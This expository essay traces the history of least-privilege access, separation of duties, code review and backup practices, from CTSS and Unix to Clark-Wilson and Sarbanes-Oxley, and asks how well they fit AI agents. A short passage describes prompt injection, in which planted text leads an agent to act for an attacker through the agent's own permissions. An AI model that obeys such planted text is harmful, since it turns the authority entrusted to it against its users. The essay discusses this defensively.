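# Least-Privilege Access and Recovery Practices in Software Operations: Their History and Their Fit to AI Agents

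## Mistakes by trusted staff and the basic terms

Least-privilege access and recovery practices limit the damage that people and programs with legitimate access can do to a software system. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions needed for the job. Recovery practices address the damage that happens anyway, by keeping copies of the data and checking that a working system can be restored from them. These practices developed around operators, the staff who run software systems, because an operator's everyday permissions are enough to wreck the service. In 2025 and 2026 some companies gave the same permissions to AI agents, which raised the question of how well rules made for employees suit a program.

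### What an operator does

An operator keeps a software system working for the people who use it. At a small company this is a programmer who also looks after the servers, while at a large one operations is a separate profession. *Zero Touch Prod*, a 2019 talk by the Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka, lists the duties as starting up and shutting down services, pushing out new configurations, planning capacity, and handling user data when necessary. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, adds emergency jobs such as deleting corrupted data or restarting a malfunctioning program.

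Almost every item on that list is dangerous when used on the wrong target. An engineer who can delete corrupted records can delete sound ones with the same command. Software can catch some of these errors. Czapiński and Wolafka, for example, suggest a check that blocks anyone from stopping a service while users are connected to it. But permission to use a delete command can't be limited to the cases where using it is wise.

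Large companies try to limit people's direct access to live systems as much as they can. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes the aim of doing maintenance through automation, "safe proxies" (programs that stand between the engineer and the system and check each request), or audited emergency access. This emergency access, called break-glass access, bypasses the normal limits, and colleagues review its use afterwards. So even at these companies, someone must still have the power to do great harm.

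The risk also grows with headcount. Czapiński and Wolafka suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such outage among n engineers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 1.4% for a team of 14 and about 75% for 1,400 engineers. The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement. But the calculation shows why a large company should expect an outage even if all its engineers are competent and well-meaning.

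### Logins, permissions and environments

A system checks an operator in two separate ways. Authentication verifies who is asking, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. They use the word "principal" for the party that receives permissions from a system and is therefore accountable for their use. A principal can be a person or a program.

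A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or of what they may do. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. A key that can only read last month's invoices has a narrow scope, while one that can create and delete any database in the company's account has a very wide scope. A person or program is over-privileged when it has more permissions than its work requires.

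Companies usually run several copies of their software. Production is the live system that real users depend on. Programmers write and try out code on development and test systems, then rehearse each change before release on staging, a copy of the production set-up. Companies keep these systems separate to shrink the blast radius, meaning everything that one action or credential could damage.

### Four kinds of harm from a permitted action

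An access check that works perfectly will still let in an engineer who is about to make a mistake. The harms that matter here all come from actions the system permitted, but they differ in who acted and why.

The simplest case is an honest mistake by an authorised person. Cloudflare (2025), a company that runs network and storage services for websites, described one in a postmortem, which is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that followed. On February 6, 2025, a staff member was handling a complaint about a phishing page on R2, its storage service, and mistakenly switched off the gateway for all R2 traffic instead of blocking the page. Every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes, though no stored data was lost. Cloudflare's teams kept separate accounts for development, staging and production, but the tool for handling complaints had no rule against acting on those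 accounts. The engineers found the cause 28 minutes into the outage, but the internal tool for switching the gateway back on depended on R2, so they had to call in a team with deeper access.

Six weeks later the same service failed again. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, recounts how engineers were replacing the gateway's credentials, a routine precaution, and left out the parameter that specifies the environment, so the new keys went to a development copy. The engineers then deleted the old keys, which production was still using, and for 1 hour and 7 minutes all writes and about 35% of reads failed. They left out the parameter again during the repair. Separate environments reduce the blast radius of a mistake, but they also let people pick the wrong environment.

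An authorised person can deliberately abuse a system without any extra permissions, and someone who knows how to keep a service running also knows how to bring it down. Saltzer and Schroeder say the biggest complication of a shared computer is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. They also don't count features that only prevent mistakes as security. An "are you sure?" prompt may stop a tired engineer, but an angry one will click through it, and he may also know where the backups are and which of his commands leave a record. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many of the tools that record what an operator types.

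Access controls can't distinguish an outsider using an employee's stolen credential from the employee. The password matches, the permissions apply, and the log shows the employee's name. A stolen credential can also belong to a program. Cloudflare, for example, had to shut out intruders who had entered through a compromised integration with Drift, another company's product. It then disconnected all third-party integrations from Salesforce, the service it used for customer records, and issued new secrets for its own services.

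The last case is a program that misuses the authority it was given. This can happen through a simple fault. Czapiński and Wolafka describe an unreviewed script, meant to reboot some servers and delete old data, in which an error in a wildcard (a symbol that stands for any name) extends the command to every machine. This could also count as an honest mistake, since a person wrote the script, and the two categories overlap. A clearer case is the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Suppose a printing service can read every file in the company, and a clerk who may not open the payroll asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, the clerk gets the payroll.

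An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions and running them through software tools. Because it is a program with authority, the harm it causes belongs, at least formally, to this last kind, although its errors can look much like an employee's. It is also open to prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a document, web page or message and wrongly treats it as instructions. Whoever planted the text then acts through the agent's permissions.

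A threat model is a statement of what may go wrong, who or what may cause it, and what that party can do. The threat model for the four kinds of harm is as follows.

| Kind of harm | What may go wrong | Who or what causes it | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A sound command hits the wrong target, or a wrong command hits the right one | An authorised employee | Anything within the credential's scope; will normally report the error and help to repair it |
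| Deliberate abuse | Sabotage, or theft of data | An authorised employee | Anything within scope, with inside knowledge of backups and logs |
| Stolen credential | Sabotage, theft or extortion | An outsider | Anything within scope until someone revokes the credential; often has to learn the system first |
| Misuse by a program | An action that nobody wanted, or one for a party with no right to it | A script, service or AI agent | Anything within the program's scope, possibly on many machines before a person notices |

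The last column begins with nearly the same words in every row because narrowing a credential's scope helps whatever the cause, which is true of few other defences. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2010) divides the risks from people's actions into inadvertent actions, deliberate actions and inaction. The table has no row for inaction because it involves no permitted action, but inaction makes every case in the table worse, as when nobody revokes an old key or checks whether a backup ran.

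### Backups, replicas and snapshots

People often use "backup" for any second copy of data, and this confusion can lead to lost data. A backup is a copy that can be used to get the application running again after a loss. A replica is a second live copy that follows every change to the original. It helps when a machine breaks but doesn't protect against a bad command. As Google's *Data Integrity* points out, the replicas receive a mistaken deletion too, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. A snapshot is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. Snapshots are quick to restore, but they often sit on the same storage as the original and can be lost with it. A soft delete hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, during which someone can undo the deletion.

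The quality of a recovery depends on how much recent data it loses, called the recovery point, and how long it takes, called the recovery time. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the American standards institute NIST, defines both as objectives that an organisation sets in advance, based on how much data loss and downtime it can tolerate. The organisation can check whether it meets them with a restore test, which is a trial recovery from backup. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* describes a full trial, in which the organisation restores the data and then brings every service back up on it.

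Operator error is only one cause of data loss. Google also lists users' own actions, application bugs, infrastructure faults, broken hardware and site disasters. A study of 19 recovery efforts at the company found that software bugs caused the most common losses that users noticed, so a backup made to guard against an engineer's mistake may well be needed first to recover from a bug.

### A worked example

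A hypothetical company has six employees and one 300 GB production database, which it backs up every night at midnight. At 18:00 one day, an engineer deletes the database, believing she is cleaning up a test system.

Suppose first that the backup sits on separate storage and works. The recovery point is midnight, so the company loses 18 hours of data, including the whole working day. At 100 megabytes per second, copying 300 GB takes 50 minutes, so the service could be back at 18:50 at the earliest. At 20 megabytes per second, the transfer alone takes more than four hours. The company won't know which speed applies until someone tests a restore.

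If the same backup file were on the disk that held the database, and the deletion erased the whole disk, the company would lose everything it had ever stored, even though the nightly job had always run without an error.

Or suppose that the engineer's credential worked only on the test database. If she types the same command with the same false belief, the production database rejects it, so the company loses nothing and needs no time to recover.

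| Set-up | Data lost |
|---|---|
| Backup on separate storage, and it works | 18 hours |
| Backup on the deleted disk | Everything |
| Credential limited to the test database | Nothing |

A replica would not have changed any of these results, because it would have copied the deletion. Snapshots every four hours would have cut the loss to two hours, if the snapshots survived the deletion.

The outcome of the example also changes if the engineer is malicious or a thief has her password, and that password also opens the separate storage. Either of them could delete the backup and then the database, and the company would again lose everything. Keeping the backup on other hardware is usually enough to protect against an honest mistake, but protecting against abuse or theft also requires keeping it inaccessible to the same credential.

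The company still needs the backup, even with narrow credentials. At least one of the six must be able to change the production database, and if that person damages it by mistake, the backup is the only way to restore it.

### The five practices

Five practices came to limit damage of this sort.

- Narrow credentials give each person and program access only to the actions and data that the work requires.
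- A second login factor, or multi-factor authentication (MFA), requires two or more different kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a physical key.
- Code review has a second person read a change before it takes effect.
- Separation of production from test systems keeps experiments, and the credentials that go with them, away from the data of real users.
- Tested restores show by trial that a backup can bring the system back, and how long that takes.

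Not all of these practices began as defences against staff error. The second login factor was designed to counter stolen passwords, and it does not prevent honest mistakes. The engineer at the invented company would have typed her password, touched her physical key and still deleted the database. Other practices serve several purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder say that least privilege primarily limits the damage from accident or error, while the Internet Security Alliance's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2005) recommends it against malicious employees. The guide also recommends secure backups and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive operation so that no one person can complete it alone.

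## Least privilege on shared computers and the all-powerful Unix account, 1961–1988

### Many users on one machine

In the early 1960s, a programmer using a large computer handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours for the result. In his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató compares this to dropping off clothes at a laundromat and recalls that a trivial typing mistake could abort the job. With time-sharing, the computer instead ran each person's program for a brief interval in turn, so many people could work at terminals at once.

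Corbató's group at MIT demonstrated its Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in November 1961, and it came into wide use in 1963. For the first time, users kept their programs and data on the machine between sessions. This was convenient, but one person's mistake could now affect everyone else's work. Corbató recalls that his group suddenly had to deal with privacy, protection and backup.

One accident on CTSS involved all its users at once. CTSS gave each user a directory of files and let only one person at a time log in to a directory. The system's own directory held both the message of the day, shown to everyone at login, and the file of all users' passwords. In time there were about a dozen system programmers, who had to make changes while people were using the machine because it ran almost continuously. The one-person rule got in their way, so they talked Corbató into an exception for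 the system directory and assured him that they would be careful.

The standard text editor still relied on the old rule that only one person could work in a directory at a time, and it always gave its temporary working file the same name. One afternoon two system programmers were editing in the same directory at once. Their temporary files got swapped, and the password file became the message of the day. For 15 or 20 minutes, anyone who logged in saw every user's password typed out at the terminal, until one user called the administrator. The staff shut the system down and spent the next twelve hours changing all the passwords.

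Neither programmer had given a wrong command. Corbató attributes the accident to people forgetting early assumptions as a system gains new uses, and to the mistakes that even skilled programmers make. But the permissions were also too wide, since editing the greeting required a login that could rewrite the password file. If the two files had been in separate directories under separate logins, the same fault in the editor could not have mixed them up. Saltzer and Schroeder describe systems that store each password only after a transformation that is hard to reverse, an idea they credit to Roger Needham. If the leaked passwords had been stored this way, they would have been much less useful to a thief.

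### Dump tapes

The same programmers also needed a way to recover files after a disk failure, so they copied, or "dumped", the disk to magnetic tape. A complete dump copies everything, while an incremental dump copies only what has changed, so it is quicker to make but leaves the current files scattered over many tapes. In *A CTSS Secondary Storage Back-up and File Retrieval Scheme*, Bailey and Daley (1964) estimated that processing the incremental tapes on the main computer would take almost as much of its time as periodically dumping all the system's files and all current users' files.

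When CTSS moved to a new file system, its incremental dumper was not yet reliable. Jerome Saltzer, a student of Corbató's, proposed three stopgap programs. One would dump all the files, and the other two would recover data, either by reloading everything or by retrieving particular files. Saltzer wrote in *Interim total dump and reload program* that he wanted them to show "a lack of sophistication", because simple programs were likely to work soon.

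MIT then joined Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric to build Multics, the successor to CTSS. *A General-Purpose File System For Secondary Storage* (Daley and Neumann, 1965) required that stored information be "safe from accidents and maliciousness". *Incremental Dump Decision Module* (Webber and Clancy, 1966) describes an incremental dumper that would copy every segment (roughly, every file) to detachable storage and ensure that two more copies followed. At a user's request, it would also dump a chosen group of files in a mutually consistent state, so that they would still match when restored. The *Multics System-Programmers' Manual* adds a periodic dump, made in duplicate, of all the directories and a minimal set of accounting and system files. Having these in one place let the staff get Multics running again quickly after a storage catastrophe.

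The detachable storage protected data from operator error as well as disk failure, because a command typed at a terminal cannot erase a tape on a shelf.

### Least privilege in the texts of 1974 and 1975

Saltzer wrote in his 1974 article *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* that every program and every privileged user should operate with the least amount of privilege needed to complete the job. In their 1975 tutorial, he and Michael Schroeder extended this principle from privileged users, such as system programmers, to all users.

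Saltzer and Schroeder give the purpose in the next sentence: "Primarily, this principle limits the damage that can result from an accident or error." They discuss misuse after that, which may surprise readers who know least privilege only as a defence against hackers. They argue that if few programs hold a privilege, there are fewer unintended or improper ways for those programs to interact, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects abuse. They end by citing the military "need-to-know" rule as an example of the principle.

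Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial puts accidents first in its case for least privilege, even though it doesn't count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. It notes that many of the most widely used commercial systems of 1975 had such features but no protection. The two positions are consistent because a missing permission, unlike a confirmation prompt, also stops a saboteur.

They also give an example of a careful person limiting his own access. A user responsible for very valuable information sometimes wants to use the computer for unrelated work. To prevent accidents, he may log in for that work as a different principal, one without access to that information, even though he is equally trustworthy under both names. This only works if he remembers which name he is using.

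Least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, which presents them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of the others apply directly to operators.

Fail-safe defaults means that nobody has access until someone grants it, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder trace to Ted Glaser in 1965. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator accidentally leaves someone off a list of people who may open a file, that person can't work and soon complains. If the list instead names the people who may *not* open the file, an omission lets someone in, and nobody has any reason to report it.

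Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder include access during start-up, shutdown, recovery and maintenance, when operators do most of their riskier work. They are also sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Yet in their own model, the system checks the list of authorised users when a program first opens a file, then keeps the answer in a fast register to save time. Removing a name from the list therefore does not stop a running program from using the file unless the system also clears the registers.

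Separation of privilege means requiring two keys. Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973, though bank safe-deposit boxes already worked this way. Once different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. This is a stronger claim than the one for least privilege, which limits how much one person can damage but doesn't prevent damage within that limit. The two-key rule also slows work more, because someone has to wait for a second keyholder, and it gives no protection if one person ends up with both keys.

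### Prescripts and the powerful administrator

If only the creator of a file can change its list of authorised users, nobody else can grant access when that person is away. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a key member of a finance department who falls ill, leaving the manager unable to let a colleague open the budget file. The usual answer is a hierarchy, in which a department administrator can change any list in the department and a system administrator can overrule the department. They object that this arrangement has no check on how the people at the top use their power.

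They observe that institutions outside computing do have such checks. A savings bank manager may pay a customer who has lost their passbook only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. In some organisations a manager may open an employee's locked cabinet, but must get the key from the security office, which records the loan in a logbook.

Their name for the equivalent in a computer is a prescript. The glossary of the tutorial defines it as a rule that must be followed before access to an object is permitted, so that there is an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed. The stated aim is to discourage abuse. In their illustration, a prescript applies when someone who already has the authority tries to change a list of authorised users, and it can trigger one of these actions:

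- The system logs the name of the person making the change.
- The change takes effect only after a day, as a cooling-off period.
- The change waits until a second person attempts the same one, which they call the "buddy" system.
- The change waits for a signal from one designated person, in the manner of a court order.

A log entry doesn't stop an honest mistake, but it helps the people who clean up afterward. A day's delay gives the person who made the mistake time to notice it, and a second person may catch it immediately. An emergency repair can't wait a day, and at three in the morning the log may be the only practical option on the list. Break-glass access is similar to logging, with a review added.

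Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that a prescript could apply to every use of a file as well as to changes in permissions, but they acknowledged that nobody had developed the idea very far in any existing or proposed system.

### Access lists and capabilities

A system can record who may do what in two main ways. Take two users, Ana and Ben, and three files.

| | Ledger | Rota | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
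| Ana | read, write | read | none |
| Ben | none | read, write | read, write |

An access control list system stores this table by column. The rota has a list that lets Ana read it and Ben read and write it. When a program asks for the rota, the system looks on the list for the name of the person accountable for that program. A capability system stores the table by row. Ana holds two unforgeable tickets, called capabilities, one for reading and writing the ledger and one for reading the rota. The system checks that the ticket covers the request and does not need to know who is presenting it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the access list to a shop clerk's list of credit customers, and the capability to a door key.

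Suppose Ben lets Ana read the memo and later regrets it. With an access list, he removes her name, and her next attempt to open the memo fails. With simple capabilities, he has given her a ticket, and she may have stored copies of it anywhere or passed some on without telling him. Unless the designers have added further controls, he can cut off her access only by destroying the memo. He also can't easily find out who can read it, because he would have to search the whole system for copies of the ticket. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss several fixes, including one proposed by David Redell in which Ana's ticket leads only to an intermediate object, which Ben can destroy to revoke her access.

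Capabilities work better than access lists when a program acts for a person. If Ana borrows a program that prints rotas and runs it under her name in an access list system, it can also rewrite the ledger, because Ana can. In a capability system, she can give the program only the capability for the rota. This applies least privilege to a single run of a program, which an ordinary access list has no entry for.

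Most real systems used both access lists and capabilities, with access lists where people set the permissions and capabilities underneath for speed. One entry in an access list could also cover a group of users, an idea that role-based access control later developed by attaching permissions to jobs instead of individuals. Access lists are useful to someone managing a company's staff because they show who can reach a file and let the manager remove a person who leaves.

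### Unix and user 0

Unix became the model for much of the software that operators run today. Ken Thompson started it after working on Multics at Bell Laboratories. According to Corbató, Thompson was frustrated with the attempts to control such a large development, so he started over with something small and added ideas one at a time as he saw how to implement them well.

Unix file permissions are simple, with one setting for the owner, one for a group and one for everybody else. Each user has a number, which the system compares with the owner's number on the file. But user 0, known as root or the superuser, can read, change or delete any file, whatever its permissions.

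Ritchie and Thompson explained the exemption in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974) with the example of backup. Programs that dump and reload the file system have to read and write everybody's files, and a superuser could run them without interference from the protection system. Unix met this reasonable need by switching off the superuser's permission checks across the whole machine, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wrote a year later that complete mediation should cover recovery and maintenance too. An operator who becomes root to restart a printer also gets the power to erase every user's files, and keeps it until he logs out. If he mistypes a delete command during that time, the system will carry out a deletion that it would have blocked before he became root.

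Unix also let ordinary users borrow another account's permissions for a specific task. Normally a program runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. If the owner of a program file sets a marker called setuid (short for "set user ID"), the program runs with the *owner's* permissions, whoever starts it. The standard example is changing a password. Only root may write to the password file, but every user needs to change their own line in it. So the program that changes passwords is setuid and owned by root, and when an ordinary user runs it, it changes only that user's line.

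Saltzer and Schroeder approved of this kind of arrangement, which they called a protected subsystem. It is a set of programs that act as caretakers for some data and are the only way to reach it. They give the example of an instructor who keeps grades on a shared machine. Each student may see his own grades and a chart for the whole class, while an assistant may enter new grades but not change old ones without the instructor's approval. A caretaker program can enforce these rules, which read and write permissions can't express. They list Unix and Multics among the few advanced designs that had tried to let users build such programs themselves.

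This is dangerous when the program's owner is root. The password program needs to write only one file, but root's permissions cover everything, so anyone who finds a fault in the program could take over the whole machine. The program's safety depends entirely on how carefully the programmer wrote it. Ritchie conceded in *On the Security of UNIX* that the very notion of a superuser is a blemish on any protection scheme.

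### What sudo prevents

When several operators shared one machine, they usually all knew the root password. Nobody could tell from the records who had done what, and when one operator left, the others had to learn a new password. Around 1980, Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer at the State University of New York at Buffalo wrote a program called sudo to grant root privileges one command at a time.

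When an operator types "sudo" before a command, the sudo program, which is setuid and owned by root, checks a configuration file to see whether that person may run that command. Current versions are usually set up to ask for the operator's own password, run the command as root, and log the operator's name and the command. They then do not ask for the password again for a few minutes, which is a small example of the remembered checks that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

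Suppose Ana's entry in the configuration file lets her restart the web server as root and nothing else. She can't delete the database as root, by accident or on purpose, and neither can a thief who has stolen her password. If she leaves the company, the administrator removes her entry without affecting anyone else. Even an operator who is allowed to run every command as root gets some protection from his own mistakes, because most of his commands run with his ordinary permissions. A stray delete command outside his own files usually fails unless he put "sudo" in front of it.

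But sudo only checks whether a rule allows the command, so it doesn't prevent mistakes that the rule permits. If an operator may delete old logs as root and types the wrong directory in an allowed command, that directory is lost. Typing "sudo" also soon becomes a habit, and a tired person does it without thinking.

Narrow rules are also harder to write than they look, because many everyday programs, including text editors, can start other programs. If Ana is allowed to edit one file as root with such an editor, she can open a command line from inside it and run any command as root, unless the administrator has set up further restrictions. The ordinary log may show only that she started the editor.

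The log is good evidence about honest people, but a dishonest operator with full root access can alter it if it is stored on the same machine. Saltzer and Schroeder had pointed out that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering when the computer stores them internally. Copying the log to a machine the operator can't reach solves most of the problem, but the administrator has to arrange this.

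### The confused deputy

Both setuid and sudo depend on a program that uses great authority on behalf of someone who has less. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story of how this went wrong about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. It was in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output there.

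The staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Ordinary users weren't allowed to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also contained BILL, which held the company's billing information.

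Then a user who had learned the name of the billing file, BILL, gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files license, and opened the file. The compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

Every check had worked as designed. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the mechanism would be the same either way. He calls the compiler a deputy because it acts for others, and confused because its authority came from two sources. It had the user's permission to write debugging output and the company's permission to write statistics, but no way to indicate which permission it was using for a given request. Prompt injection has a similar structure, with an AI agent in the compiler's place.

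Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files to another directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The compiler's debugging-output code was correct until the staff added the licence for a different purpose. The editor at MIT had gone wrong in much the same way, when the system programmers got their exception to the one-person rule.

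Tymshare's actual repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. This fixed the compiler, because a request to open BILL with the user's authority would fail. But some other applications soon needed more than two authorities, some of which did not involve files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown so complicated that Hardy's last written version of them contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

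Least privilege would have saved the billing file, but it could not have fully protected the statistics. If the staff had permitted the compiler to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, the request for BILL would have failed. But the user could still have named STAT as his output file, and the compiler would have destroyed the statistics. The permission can't be narrowed any further because the compiler needs to write to that file. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that anyone trying to solve the problem without capabilities must protect STAT too. Least privilege reduces what a confused deputy can damage, but the deputy can still be misled into damaging the files it needs to write to.

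His own solution is capabilities, which work like tickets that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. The compiler would have to present one of these tickets to write anything. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to hand over, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it.

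This diagnosis of the compiler case seems right. Hardy's wider claim, that capabilities must be the foundation of the whole system, needs more caution. He was senior architect at Key Logic, which made a capability system called KeyKOS, and he reports that its performance was excellent but gives no measurements. He also doesn't discuss in detail the problems of revoking and tracing tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described, which matter a lot to a company with staff turnover.

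Unix had part of the idea. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, gives the file descriptor, a handle to one open file, as an example of a capability. When a Unix user directs a program's output to a file from the command line, the command interpreter opens the file with the user's permissions and passes the program only the handle. If Tymshare's users had supplied the debugging file this way, the attempt to open BILL would have failed before the compiler started.

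## Inspection, separation of duties and code review, 1976–2024

Narrow permissions could not have protected Tymshare's statistics file, because the compiler needed to write to it. When a person or program must have access that could do damage, another safeguard is to have a second person check the work. Programmers used such checks to find mistakes, and accountants used them to stop theft. A later rule, that nobody may release a software change alone, served both purposes.

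### Fagan's inspections at IBM

The best-known early inspection method for programmers came from IBM in 1976. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes a formal meeting where a small team goes through a design or program piece by piece to look for errors. Testing would find many of the same errors later, but Fagan estimated that fixing them early was 10 to 100 times cheaper.

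A team normally has four members. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The others are the designer, the coder who wrote the program from the design, and the tester. If one person did both the design and the coding, a coder from a similar project takes the coder's role. The author therefore attends but does not lead the inspection, unlike in a walk-through, the less formal meeting many teams already held, which the author usually led.

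An inspection has five steps:

1. In the overview, the team learns what the design is for. Code inspections can usually skip this step.
2. In preparation, each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. In the inspection meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material and covers every piece of logic at least once. The others look for errors, and the moderator records them. Nobody may go hunting for solutions.
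4. In rework, the author fixes the errors.
5. In follow-up, the moderator checks the fixes. If the author has changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan's inspections were slow. He allowed an hour for about 150 lines of code and limited sessions to two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. For systems programming, a whole inspection took 90 to 100 hours of staff time. He insisted that managers never use the results to appraise programmers.

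His main study followed one part of a large operating system, which three programmers designed and 13 coded. Coding productivity rose by 23%, even after counting the time spent on inspections. Inspecting the design saved 94 programmer hours per thousand lines and inspecting the code saved 51, but a third inspection, after the first tests, took 20 hours more than it saved. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through walk-throughs.

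The insurance company Aetna tried inspections on a program of 4,439 statements. Its estimating software predicted 62 programmer days, and the work took 46.5, including the inspection meetings. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. No more errors turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use, so inspections had caught 82% of the known errors.

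These are good results, but the evidence is thin. Fagan was reporting on his own employer's method, and he warned that the figures couldn't represent every situation. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for its customers, likewise told each installation to judge the technique's usefulness for itself. The Aetna saving is measured against a computer's estimate, and the 82% excludes errors that nobody encountered within six months. Fagan did address the objection that people work harder when they know someone is studying them. Once inspections had become routine, he drew another sample at random from ordinary work and found a gain of 22%.

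The 38% figure compares a strict procedure with a loose one. Both groups of programs had second readers, so it doesn't measure the value of having a second reader.

### Clark and Wilson's rule for commercial systems

Fagan's method assumes that everyone at an inspection wants the program to work. Accountants had long organised offices without that assumption, and in a 1987 paper David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned their practices into a model for computers. Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that a business usually cares more about the integrity of its records, meaning that nobody, even with a valid login, should be able to corrupt them by fraud or error. Computing societies and government bodies held a meeting about the paper that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on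 Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

The model has two main parts. The first is that users may change protected data only through approved procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. A bookkeeper can't type in a new balance, for example, but must run a procedure that enters a payment in two accounts so that the books still balance. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. This is narrower than a Unix file permission, which would let the bookkeeper write anything to the ledger. Each procedure also logs what it did in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the operation.

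The second part is separation of duties, including a rule that whoever certifies a procedure as correct may not run it.

Clark and Wilson illustrate separation of duties with a purchase. Suppose a company buys ten servers. A buyer enters the order, a warehouse clerk records what arrives, and an accounts clerk enters the supplier's invoice. A fourth person can authorise payment only if the three records agree.

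| What happens | Order | Delivery | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary purchase | 10 | 10 | 10 | Company pays |
| The buyer invents a supplier and bills for servers that don't exist | 10 | 0 | 10 | Payment stops |
| The accounts clerk types an extra zero | 10 | 10 | 100 | Payment stops |
| The buyer wants 10 but orders 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Company pays |

The second row is fraud and the third is a typing error. The procedure stops both, without anyone having to tell them apart, because people who worked separately produced records that disagree. The fraud would succeed only if the buyer recruited the warehouse clerk, and the error would get through only if two people made the same mistake.

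The case in the last row gets through because everyone downstream correctly followed a wrong instruction. Software review can fail in the same way. At Atlassian in 2022, a script that colleagues had reviewed deleted customers' live sites because its author had the wrong list of targets.

These safeguards depend on the payment procedure itself. If the programmer who maintains it can also run a new version on the live accounts, he can remove the comparison, pay his invented supplier and put the comparison back. He could also break the procedure by accident and pay every invoice twice. Clark and Wilson therefore separate certifying a procedure from running it. Changing how the company's money moves then takes at least two people, which applies a rule from the accounts department to programmers.

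Certification is a weak point in the model because it depends on a person reading the procedure and judging it correct. Clark and Wilson's rules can't guarantee that the reviewer reads it well. An operator who edits the database by hand during an emergency bypasses the model entirely.

### How the rule reached software change control

American companies had to take internal controls seriously after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports. Section 404 also requires management to assess, every year, the internal controls behind those reports.

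The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affected programmers through auditors, although it doesn't mention code review. Auditors reasoned that if a billing program calculates the revenue figure, anyone who can change the program on their own can change the figure. In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's first standard on internal control over financial reporting listed controls over program changes among those that support reliable accounts. An auditor picks some changes from the past year and asks for evidence that someone other than the author approved each one before release.

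The payment-card industry was more explicit. Its security standard, PCI DSS, dates from December 2004 and binds companies that handle card data. Under version 4.0, published in 2022, if a company reviews its custom code by hand, the reviewers must know secure coding and must not include the code's author, and management must approve the result before release.

Many companies met such demands with a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes before they go into production. In *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Yates says that companies sometimes set up these boards to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley or to enforce separation of duties, and sometimes after a run of failed releases. Board members often come from outside the team and, unlike the inspectors in Fagan's meeting, may never have seen the code.

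### From meetings to review of each change

Meanwhile, programmers were giving up inspection meetings. Getting four busy people into a room takes time, and one study found that scheduling wasted 20% of the interval in traditional inspections. Open-source projects, whose volunteers publish their code for anyone to use and improve, couldn't hold such meetings because their members were spread around the world.

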